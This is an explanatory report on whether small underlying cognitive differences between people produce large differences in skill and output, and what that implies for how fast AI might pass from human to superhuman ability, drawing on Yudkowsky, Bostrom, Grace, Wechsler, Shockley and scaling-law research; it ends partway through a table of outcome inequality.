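# Can small cognitive differences produce large differences in skill? The argument and its use in AI takeoff debates

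## The argument and where it came from

Human brains share the same parts and layout, but people achieve very different amounts with them. A few physicists, novelists and chess players do work that most others in their field could not match in a lifetime. Psychologists have long asked how such similar brains can produce such different results. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the question because the answer seems to bear on how fast machines will improve once they come near human ability.

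*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Early writers often used "fast takeoff" to mean one lasting hours, days or weeks. This report follows a looser usage that includes takeoffs of up to a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a slow takeoff as very gradual progress from below human level to above it, and a fast one as progress that reaches a critical mass near human level and then accelerates. A longer takeoff would give people more time to notice what AI systems can do, and to correct faults, before the systems surpass them.

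### The line from mouse to superintelligence

The best-known picture in this debate comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used to draw it in lectures. It has two scales of intelligence. The first shows intelligence as people encounter it in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. On the second, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost together, and the line extends far to the right, into the region of possible superintelligence.

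Yudkowsky's reason was that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Perhaps only some minor genetic differences separate them, and he compared these to engine tweaks. That makes them close neighbours in what he called the space of brain designs, much closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished, because he reserved the right of the line for imagined minds such as a planet-sized computer.

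The drawing combines two separate claims, that there is a great deal of room above Einstein and that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is small compared with the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. Hofstadter could have been right about the human part of the line and Yudkowsky about the room above it. The list of shared brain parts is also weak support for the claim about chimpanzees. A commenter on the original post at the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. Judged by shared brain parts, the whole distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny, so the list gives no reason to put the large gap below the village idiot.

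The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. This claim concerns only how much room there is above human intelligence. In a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom went further and made a claim about speed. He said AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and more again to reach that of the village idiot, "and a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the theoretical physicist. He was more guarded in the book, where he allowed that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

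Yudkowsky's essay gives no dates, but Alexander added some in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) to show what the drawing would imply as a forecast. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knew it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander had once found this convincing, but by 2017 he doubted it because machines had taken decades to go from the level of a mediocre human chess player to that of an excellent one.

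### Two conclusions from the same facts

Joined to the inequality of human achievement, the drawing suggests a longer argument. Call it the Pareto-style argument, after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist who studied how unequally people share income and wealth. It has four steps:

1. The underlying differences between people's minds are small.
2. The outcomes people achieve differ enormously.
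3. So small gains in cognition have large effects.
4. So AI may pass quickly from ordinary to extraordinary ability.

This argument is in some tension with the drawing that inspired it. Yudkowsky treated the apparent gap between Einstein and the village idiot as mostly an illusion of people who only ever meet other people. The Pareto-style argument needs the gap to be real, at least in its results, since otherwise a small gain in cognition would make little difference. Yudkowsky did not regard the size of such effects as settled. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) listed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" (roughly, how much further ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself) among open questions that had received little attention.

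Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, made an early and direct case against inferring fast machine progress from human variation. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) rejects a closely related argument, which holds that the slowest and sharpest humans have almost identical brains, so the range of human intelligence must be narrow and AI will cross it very quickly. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one requires, and it can be repaired in an afternoon. A first car built from scratch contains none of that work, so its builder should not conclude that it will soon be very fast once it reaches two miles per hour. Similarly, the smartest people may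 be better instances of the human design without having a better design, and AI developers do not have that design.

Grace added a reason to expect people to vary widely in intelligence, however hard intelligence is to engineer. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. If many of them impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence by an amount that depends on the balance between mutation and selection, and that amount will be little evidence of how hard it is to design a better mind. She also argued that the original reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines passed the dead-human level long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

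A commenter on her post objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and took this as support for her point, since it shows that things can look similar and still differ in the way that matters. The same commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better instances of whatever design they already have. Grace thought this unlikely, because developers putting great effort into AI would hardly leave a good design broken when it was easy to fix. I think she generalises too quickly here from repairs to size.

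Her reply covers repairs but not scale, because a design that performs poorly when trained with little computation can improve a good deal when trained with more.

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same inequality. They reason that if outcomes differ enormously, the human range is wide and AI will need a long time to cross it. Alexander illustrated this reasoning with a hypothetical "zoological IQ" scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reaches the chimpanzee's 20 points in five years gains four points a year. At that pace it needs another 45 years to reach Einstein, including more than 37 between the village idiot and Einstein.

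The calculation assumes a steady pace, and Alexander saw how the conclusion could flip. If evolution carried our ancestors so far beyond other apes in so short a time, then intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Estimating how long AI will take to cross the human range therefore requires knowing the speed of progress as well as the width of the range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* defends a wide range, but holds that human variation on its own supports hardly any conclusion about the pace of AI. For that, it uses separate evidence on how long machines took to cross the range in particular games.

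Both readings assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption and cite Bostrom as one of those who make it. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any single score requires deciding how much each task counts. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, a very different score. On this view, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein depends on the weights, and so does the date on which AI crosses it. The objection is weaker against claims about a single task, such as chess or proving theorems, because performers are much easier to rank there, so there is good reason to state the argument task by task.

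### Underlying difference, skill and outcome

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three things:

- An *underlying difference* is a difference between minds themselves, in brain, learning speed or memory, before training and circumstances act on it.
- *Skill* is how well someone performs a given task now, whatever the cause.
- An *outcome* is what the skill yields: games won, papers published, prizes, money, discoveries.

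How underlying differences affect skill and how skill affects outcomes are separate questions, and evidence on one is not evidence on the other. Two people with equal gifts can differ hugely in skill if only one of them has practised for twenty years, so researchers studying the first question have to compare people with similar training or watch how fast they learn. The second question requires them to find out how competition, luck and reputation turn skill into results, since winning or losing a final can produce hugely different outcomes for two people of nearly equal skill.

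AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. This ratio measures outcomes, and AI Impacts grants that it is unclear how much such ratios reflect general cognitive ability rather than learning or non-cognitive skills. Jensen (1996), a psychologist writing on genius, thought the upper limit of genius in some fields was "astronomically higher than its lower limit", but he also warned that the literature on genius, including his own chapter, offered little beyond biographical anecdote and speculation.

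How far apart people are in skill depends on the task, even when skill can be measured cleanly. According to AI Impacts' figures, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile, though all of them have bodies of nearly the same design.

Applying the argument to AI requires a further step, from skill to what AI Impacts calls development effort, the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. Grace's rocket cars illustrate this step. Two levels of skill that are close together in human biology may be years of engineering apart, and two that are far apart in biology may take little engineering to get between.

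### Distributions and ratings

On a *bell curve*, or normal distribution, most cases lie near the average, and numbers fall quickly on both sides. The usual unit of spread is the *standard deviation* (SD). About two thirds of cases lie within one SD of the average, and about one in 740 lies more than three SDs above it. If the men in a population have an average height of 175 centimetres and an SD of 7, about one in 740 is taller than 196 centimetres, which is only 12% above average.

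A quantity has a *log-normal distribution* if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when the quantity is the product of many independent factors. Each SD of the logarithm multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount, whereas each SD on an ordinary bell curve adds a fixed amount. Suppose the median scientist publishes 10 papers and each SD doubles the number. A scientist one SD above the median publishes 20 papers, and a scientist two SDs above publishes 40. One scientist in 740 is at least three SDs above the median and publishes at least 80 papers, eight times the median.

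In a *Pareto distribution*, the share of cases above a value *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible value and α sets how quickly the share falls as *x* rises. If 10,000 novelists each sell at least 1,000 copies and α is 2, then 100 of them sell at least 10,000 copies and one sells at least 100,000. About one novelist in 740 sells at least 27,000 copies, some 19 times the median. A lower α means more inequality. When α is about 1.16, the top fifth holds 80% of the total.

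Log-normal and Pareto distributions are *heavy-tailed*, meaning a few cases hold a large share of the total. A heavy tail in outcomes can have different causes. A scientist with 80 papers may have talent amplified by several multiplying factors, or ordinary talent and a run of luck, and the paper count is consistent with both explanations.

Chess offers a finer measure of skill than prizes or publications. An *Elo rating* is a number computed from a player's game results. Only the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% of the points, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. AI Impacts puts the human range at roughly 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. The ratings don't show whether those 2,000 points are a large or small gap in chess ability, and people were still disputing this on internet forums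 in 2023.

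## How much human minds differ underneath

The idea that people's minds differ only a little is older than the debate about AI. David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose name is still on widely used intelligence tests, defended it in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935; second edition 1952). He tried to measure the range of human ability, which can seem almost limitless when we think of an Einstein or a Shakespeare, and concluded that it was small. According to Stephenson's (1936) review of the book, Wechsler also claimed that a genius has very little more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight advantage leads to vast differences in what the two produce. The first three steps of the Pareto-style argument were thus in print some seventy years before Yudkowsky's drawing.

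### Ratios between people

To say that one person has twice as much of something as another, a scale needs a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing at all. Weight has one. Wechsler searched the literature for suitable measurements and used about ninety sets, on groups of some 200 people up to nearly 100,000. In each set he divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the 2nd. He left out the lowest and highest person because errors of measurement do most harm at the extremes. These are some of the ratios that Stephenson lists:

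| Measure | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height (American soldiers) | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios rise with the complexity of the task, but few exceed three. Some depend on an arbitrary zero point. The ratio for body temperature is 1.04 on the thermometer's scale, but would be below 1.01 if measured from absolute zero. IQ has no true zero, so its ratio of 2.30 does not mean that one person has 2.30 times as much intelligence as another.

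Stephenson accepted the physical ratios but doubted the mental ones. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test as part of the entrance examination at University College London, and scores near the two extremes were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought a test with more questions would widen the gap, because each question had a time limit and the weakest candidates rarely finished one in time. If so, the ratio depends partly on how the examiner wrote and timed the test. It also depends on who is included. AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks goes down to zero, since some people are in comas and others have impairments of every degree. If those people are included, the ratio has no upper limit.

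Using Wechsler's figures to support the first premise has a deeper problem. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* observes that he used "capacity" to mean present ability. The word ordinarily refers to potential, as a car boot's capacity is how much luggage it could hold, however much is in it now. Wechsler's ratios for card sorting or the high jump therefore describe skill, including the effects of practice, and the underlying differences could be smaller or larger.

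A commenter in the online discussion *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, however, was struck that so many of the ratios fall between two and three when nothing obvious rules out ten or a hundred, and concluded that people are all built in much the same way. That seems right for bodies, but the evidence for minds comes from a handful of tasks whose scales someone had to choose.

Digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, is a mental measure with a better claim to a true zero. Most adults manage about seven digits, or four or five backwards, and they differ little from one another. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student with an ordinary span of seven who could repeat 79 digits after about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. When the experimenters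 switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. His skill had grown elevenfold while his underlying short-term memory stayed the same, so people with similar underlying memories can differ greatly in performance.

### Learning speed

Psychologists can reduce the effect of earlier training by giving everyone an unfamiliar task and counting the attempts they need to master it. They have often used the oddity problem, in which the subject sees several objects and finds a reward under the one that differs from the rest. In harder versions, the other objects also differ from each other, and the subject has to work out which property matters.

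A commenter in *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* took figures from one such experiment of the 1960s. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760 and the best humans 138. The commenter judged the gap between the children and the best humans (622 trials) to be similar in size to the gap between the monkeys and the children (710 trials). The human gap is much larger when measured as a ratio, because the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed less than twice as many as the children. Neither calculation fits the view that all humans are clustered closely together, far ahead of the apes.

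The children are a poor stand-in for slow adults, because a five-year-old will become much quicker by growing up. The commenter also warned that this was a single old paper, and other experiments support that caution. Thomas and Frost (1983), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*, cite work from 1961 in which apes learned a hard version of the problem in 530 to 640 trials, fewer than the children needed in the experiment above. Their own four squirrel monkeys took between 520 and 1,200 trials on one task, so the slowest needed more than twice as many as the fastest, even within one species. The choice of objects mattered even more. The monkeys needed 13 trials on average when the odd cylinder differed clearly in size from the others, and 109 when the difference was slight.

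Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, advises against using trial counts to compare the intelligence of species, since eyesight, dexterity and hunger all affect the count. Squirrel monkeys in his laboratory needed about 400 trials to solve a problem that college students solved in 34, but he declined to conclude from this that the students were more intelligent. In a 1950s maze experiment he describes, the eastern painted turtle outperformed the rabbit and the cat. For years, rats did badly on a test of how quickly animals learn to learn, but the test almost always used visual cues. *Oddity* (Thomas, 2019) reports that four rats given scented ping-pong balls instead averaged 87% correct on the second trial of a new problem, which compares well with a chimpanzee's score on the visual version.

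These objections apply most strongly to the chimpanzee's position on the line, and less to comparisons among people, who mostly share the same senses and hands and can be told what to do. Wechsler's largest ratio, 3.81, also came from a learning task, with only human subjects. People therefore probably differ more in how fast they learn than in how high they jump, although none of these experiments tested enough adults to show how much more.

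### From neurons to computing power

Another way to measure underlying differences is to look at the brain itself and convert what one finds into the units of machine learning. The pseudonymous forum writer tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tried this. "OOM" stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten, and "compute" is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The estimate has five steps:

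1. The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people with an SD of 10% to 17% of the average. Take 17%.
2. Brain volume serves as a stand-in for the number of neurons. It accounts for 5% to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. Take 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.05, or about 0.224.
3. Now imagine that neurons had to produce all the variation in scores by themselves. Their SD would have to be 1/0.224 = 4.47 times larger, or 76%.
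4. The highest of ten billion people on a bell curve should be about 6.5 SDs above the average. This person has 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the median number of "effective" neurons.
5. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needs about 36 times the compute to make good use of six times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

A world-historical genius would thus be about 1.5 orders of magnitude above the median person, slightly less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. tickybob calls this a toy model that is easy to find flaws in, and gives no sources for its inputs.

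The inputs matter less than the form of the calculation. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence in more than 13,000 people, close to the figure in step 2. Using that correlation raises the genius to almost seven times the median. Using the other end of both of tickybob's ranges lowers the genius to 2.7 times the median and the compute to about seven times. All these answers are within about one order of magnitude of each other.

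The bell curve in step 4 is a bigger problem. If the SD is 76% of the average, anyone more than 1.3 SDs below average, about one person in eleven, would have a negative number of effective neurons. The obvious fix is to make each SD multiply the number of neurons by a fixed factor. With an SD of 0.76 in the natural logarithm, that factor is about 2.1, and 6.5 such steps put the genius at 140 times the median. Squaring this, as step 5 requires, gives nearly 20,000 times the compute. The same measurements now give a human range of more than four orders of magnitude, up from 1.5. This version also fits step 5 better, since in machine learning each equal improvement usually requires multiplying size by the same factor.

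The estimate therefore depends most on whether the causes of intelligence add or multiply. A commenter on the post, niplav, wrote that if brain volume, the insulation of nerve fibres and the number of synapses per neuron multiply together, one very poor value makes overall ability low, and ability has a heavy-tailed distribution. If they add, a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another, and ability follows a bell curve. tickybob favoured addition because test scores follow a bell curve and the genetics of intelligence looks additive. Another commenter replied that test publishers rescale the raw results to produce the curve. The genetic evidence has a similar weakness because it is based on the same rescaled scores. Rescaling can make causes that multiply look additive, since the logarithm of a product is a sum.

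Step 5 has an error in the opposite direction. Its factor of 36 comes from multiplying both model size and training data by six, but a genius does not have six times as much experience as other people. With the same amount of data, six times the neurons would mean about six times the compute, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

Counting neurons may be the wrong approach. A commenter on the post pointed out that a language model has the same number of artificial neurons before training, when it can do nothing, as it has afterwards. The commenter expected most human variation to lie in how neurons connect, which depends on genes and experience. The estimate treats all such differences as extra neurons, so it is better read as an illustration of scale than as a measurement of the human range.

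### The scaling-law puzzle

If brain size explains only about a twentieth of the differences in test scores, something else has to explain the rest. The essay *Scaling laws vs individual differences* raises the same problem using machine learning. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word. Over a wide range of model sizes, loss falls slowly, as a power of size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the exponent at about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of 5%. A model 17% larger, the equivalent of one SD in the neuron estimate, has a loss only 1.2% lower.

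Normal human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two. If brains obeyed a similar law, people should be nearly equal in ability. Yet someone 3 SDs below the average IQ struggles with simple intellectual tasks, while according to the essay, people 3 SDs above it are responsible for most intellectual advances. The claim about advances overstates the evidence, because discoveries depend on much besides IQ, but the contrast still needs explaining. Some savants can also do enormous calculations in their heads, though their brains seem to differ only slightly from other people's.

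The essay considers four explanations. One is that the underlying differences are small but have large effects. We can observe which tasks a person can do, but not the person's loss. If many tasks become possible within a narrow range of loss, and humans happen to be in that range, a tiny improvement makes many more tasks possible. The essay supposes that more tasks become possible per unit of improvement as loss approaches its minimum, perhaps enough to cancel out the slow returns to size. This explanation restates the Pareto-style argument in machine learning terms, and it is the only one of the four that supports both of that argument's premises.

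Another possibility is that human differences are small even in performance and only look large to other humans. Testers choose problems that some people solve and others don't. They leave out the huge number of things that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face, and everything that no one can do. Yudkowsky took much the same view of Einstein and the village idiot. The essay treats this explanation as partly right but probably not the whole story, because the ability to make technological advances is useful by any standard and people clearly differ in it.

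In the remaining explanations, the underlying differences are not small. Brains of similar size may differ in how well they work because each person carries a different load of harmful mutations. The essay guesses that these mutations add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would do little harm to object recognition, which the brain does in one quick sweep, but much more to a chain of reasoning, where each step relies on the one before. It could also explain why people with high IQs tend to react faster, since a noisy brain has to gather signals for longer before it can be sure. On this view, a person without any harmful mutations would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

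Alternatively, people's brains may differ in design, so that some gain more than others from the same number of neurons. The author at first found this unlikely, because such differences should show up in brain scans and produce a few distinct types of people instead of a smooth spread. A commenter suggested a milder version. Machine-learning engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, and a poor choice can spoil the result. The brain must have many similar settings, including the exact timing at which two neurons strengthen their connection, and small genetic differences could shift each of them slightly. The author agreed that this was more plausible than differences in overall design.

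Another commenter explains why brain size can matter so much between species and so little between people. An engineer can train the same model at ten different sizes and change nothing else. Human brains are more like models trained with slightly different settings, on chips that each make different arithmetic errors. Averaging over a species cancels out this noise and leaves the effect of size, but between two individuals the noise can easily be larger than that effect. If that is right, it mostly resolves the puzzle, because scaling laws predict the effect of changing size alone, and size is a small part of what differs between people.

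Genetic studies give some support to a weaker version of the essay's mutation account. *Ultra-rare disruptive and damaging mutations influence educational attainment in the general population* (Ganna and colleagues, 2016) found that people with more very rare, damaging variants in genes that tolerate little change had spent fewer years in education. Those variants explained less of the difference between people than common ones did. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied almost 486,000 adults and identified eight genes in which rare variants have large effects on cognitive function. The effects of rare and common variants were additive. Harmful mutations therefore lower some people's scores, but much of the inherited variation comes from common variants with tiny effects, many of which may be neither new nor plainly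 harmful. Both kinds of variant make minds differ before training. Some of the variants seem to affect intelligence through brain size, but a comment on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* puts the genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence well below 1, so genes must also act in other ways.

### How much of skill is training

None of this shows how far apart two people would be if they had the same upbringing. A commenter in *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* remarked that the median person a thousand years ago could not write or do arithmetic. Schooling changed that without any change in brains. Stephenson went further in 1936, believing that most people of good intelligence could achieve great things in mathematics, medicine or politics if they had sound training.

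Interest complicates the question because people partly choose their own training. In the comments on *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, one parent described an eight-year-old who interrupted a dinner conversation to announce a discovery about exponentiation. A child who thinks about mathematics all day gets far more practice than a classmate, and that interest may be partly inherited. The essay's author replied that some general ability exists apart from interests. Both can be true, and a small initial difference in interest or talent may then lead to a large difference in hours of practice.

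Chess is the best place to examine this because players have ratings and often remember how much they practised. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) combined earlier studies and found that chess skill had average correlations of about 0.24 with several mental abilities, including reasoning with new problems and short-term memory, so each ability accounts for about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlation for reasoning was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults, and it was lower among ranked players than unranked ones.

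Selection could produce this pattern even if intelligence still matters after the early stages of learning. Players who reason less quickly and practise little tend to give up or never earn a ranking. The slower reasoners who remain in a sample of strong players have usually made up for it with extra work or have some other advantage. The correlation within such a group will therefore be low even if reasoning ability strongly affected who got into it. This makes the figure of 0.11 a poor guide to how well a randomly chosen adult would play after ten years of training.

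Studies of practice have the same limit. *Deliberate practice* is practice designed to improve performance, as opposed to playing for fun. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, found that it accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, around a twentieth in education, and hardly any in professions. The other three quarters in games includes the effects of coaching quality and starting age, as well as errors in people's memory of how many hours they practised years ago, so it can't all be attributed to talent. The quarter linked to practice isn't all due to training either, because people who improve quickly have more reason to continue.

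The most informative figures are again about learning speed. For *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked players in Argentina how long they had practised before becoming masters. The fastest had needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest about 23,600. Hours have a true zero, so the ratio of nearly eight to one is meaningful, and it is well above nearly all of Wechsler's. All of these players became masters, so the ratio leaves out anyone who would have needed longer. Differences in teaching and errors in memory must explain part of the gap. Unless they explain almost all of it, some people learn chess several times faster than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the underlying differences are small.

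Long-term studies of gifted children measure ability before most training takes place. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the 1970s, gave the SAT, a university admissions test, to children of about 12 and followed the high scorers for decades. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) examined 1,586 participants in the top 1% of ability for their age. More than 25 years later, those with higher early mathematics scores were more likely to hold a patent or to have published a scientific paper. This was also true among people with the same level of degree, so longer education does not fully explain it. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people whose early scores put them in about the top one in 10,000. About 44% of them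 earned doctorates, compared with around 2% of Americans in general.

These results count against the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the underlying differences. A 12-year-old's SAT score already reflects lessons, books and interest in the subject, and a high score can lead to advanced classes and encouragement that other children don't get. Doctorates and patents are also outcomes, so a large difference in how often people obtain them need not mean an equally large difference in ability. Everyone in the 2008 study came from the top 1%, so it could not compare them with people of average ability who received the same teaching, which is the comparison needed to test the first premise.

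## How multiplied factors widen small differences

Patents and publications can vary far more between people than the abilities behind them. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), which AI Impacts cites, the physicist Shockley counted scientists' papers and found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger gap than any of Wechsler's ratios. He suggested that several small advantages can combine to produce a very large advantage in output.

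### Output as a product

A scientist has to get several things right to publish a paper. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people*, quote Shockley's list of eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with changes. Shockley treated output *P* as the product of a person's scores on all of them:

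*P* = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈

A scientist who is average at everything scores 1 on each factor and has an output of 1. A scientist who is 50% better on all eight has an output of 1.5⁸, or about 26. If output were the average of the eight scores, the second scientist would produce only 1.5 times as much as the first.

Multiplying makes sense when each stage works on the previous stage's output. Someone who finds twice as many good problems as a colleague, and solves twice as large a share of them, solves four times as many. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* uses Shockley's model to challenge the expectation that small differences in ability produce small differences in output. In the same model, one weak factor can offset most of the gain from the others. An AI system that was 50% better than the average scientist on seven factors, but only a tenth as good on the eighth, would produce just 1.7 times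 as much.

Shockley's second explanation needs only one underlying difference. People may vary slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once, and each additional idea doubles the number of possible combinations. Seven ideas have 128 subsets (counting the empty one), and eight have 256. He labeled both explanations as speculations in a heading.

There is little direct evidence that abilities multiply. Psychologists have tested whether traits such as intelligence and personality add or multiply in their effect on job performance. Daniel and Todd report that Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson (1998) found that adding fitted four data sets, which cast doubt on three earlier papers, and that a 2017 meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues also favoured adding. Most of this research concerns ordinary jobs, where the two rules are hard to tell apart. An employee who is 10% above average on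 two traits is 20% ahead if they add and 21% ahead if they multiply. The two rules' predictions differ greatly only when there are many factors or large differences, as there may be in science.

### Whether the advantages come together

Few people are 50% better than average at eight different things. Suppose a scientist one SD above the median on a factor is 50% better at it than the median scientist. If the eight factors are independent, only about one scientist in 2.5 million is at least that good on all of them. If the factors always rise and fall together, about one in six is.

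The effect also appears when the differences are much smaller. Take eight factors whose natural logarithms each have an SD of 0.1, so that one SD on any of them is worth about 10%. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. If every pair of factors has a correlation *r*, the logarithm of output has an SD of

0.1 × √(8 × (1 + 7*r*))

If the factors are independent, *r* is 0 and the SD is 0.28, because a strength in one factor is often offset by a weakness in another. Someone three SDs above the median then produces e^0.85, or about 2.3 times the median. If the factors are perfectly correlated, *r* is 1, the SD is 0.8, and someone at the same rank produces about 11 times the median. A correlation of 0.5 gives about six times the median. The factors are equally variable in all three cases, so knowing how much people differ in each ability is not enough to predict how much they differ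 in output.

Suppose Shockley's fifty-fold gap separates the best and worst of a hundred publishing scientists, who should be about five SDs apart if the logarithm of output is normally distributed. Eight independent factors can produce that gap if each rises 32% per SD. If the factors are perfectly correlated, each needs to rise only 10%. Among a thousand people ranked from lowest to highest on a factor, the 999th would be about five times as high as the 2nd in the independent case and 1.8 times as high in the correlated case. Most of Wechsler's mental ratios fall between these two values, so his modest differences and Shockley's large ones are compatible if the factors are partly correlated.

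Daniel and Todd point out that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the factors are positively correlated. But several items on Shockley's list, such as submitting the paper and persisting with changes, depend as much on temperament as on cognition, and a clever scientist may be no more persistent than a dull one. Developers might improve many of a machine's abilities at once by training a larger model, which would resemble a positive correlation between factors, but we can't tell from human publication records whether machine abilities improve together in this way.

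### The laboratory records

Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve, as his model predicts, though he noticed deviations. A decade later, the physicist Clarence Zener returned to the data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968), which describes 161 men at Los Alamos who together published 258 papers in four years. More than a third published none. Zero has no logarithm, so a log-normal distribution can describe these men only if each had an underlying publication rate above zero but too low to produce a paper in four years.

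Zener multiplied factors, as Shockley had, but assumed that people are spread evenly between zero and a maximum on each one. The average person is then halfway up each factor, and average output is 1/2ⁿ of the highest possible output, where *n* is the number of factors. With three factors, the model closely fitted the Los Alamos data, including the data's deviations from a log-normal distribution, and implied a maximum of about 13 papers, eight times the average of 1.6. Zener was pleased that the number of factors was three, because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.

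This success weakens the case for small underlying differences. A person at the 90th percentile of one of Zener's factors has nine times as much of it as a person at the 10th. Three factors that vary this much can therefore fit the same kind of records as many factors that vary a little, so the records alone are not evidence for one account over the other.

Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, examined 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916 whose names began with A or B. About 58% had a single paper, and the most prolific had 346. Log-normal and Pareto distributions fitted the data only at low and moderate levels of success, while a model that multiplied eight capped factors fitted nearly the whole range. Zener attributed three of the factors to the scientist, four to surroundings such as time and technical help, and one to how well the scientist's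 field matched the coverage of *Chemical Abstracts*, but these labels are guesses. He chose eight because it was the smallest number that could account for the gap between the average author and the most prolific one, so that one author strongly influenced the result.

Ceilings also change the effect of correlation. With eight capped factors, the highest possible output is 256 times the average if the factors are independent, but only nine times the average if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation raises the average by putting many more people near the ceiling, but it can't lift anyone above it. So the rule that correlated factors produce more extreme people holds only while there is room left to improve.

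Later counts cover far more people but don't settle the shape of the distribution. *Publish or perish* examined over three million authors from 1969 to 2004 and found that a log-normal described them well, but so did two power laws (the type of distribution that includes the Pareto) joined together. In six journals, *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) found a log-normal up to a certain number of papers and a heavier tail beyond it. By contrast, Zener's chemists included fewer extremely prolific authors than a log-normal predicts. The shape of the tail evidently depends on which scientists and journals a researcher counts.

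### How unequal outcomes are

Daniel and Todd reviewed research on many kinds of work and compared the share of the total held by the top 1% of people or companies. If everyone did equally well, that share would be 1%.

| Outcome | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% |
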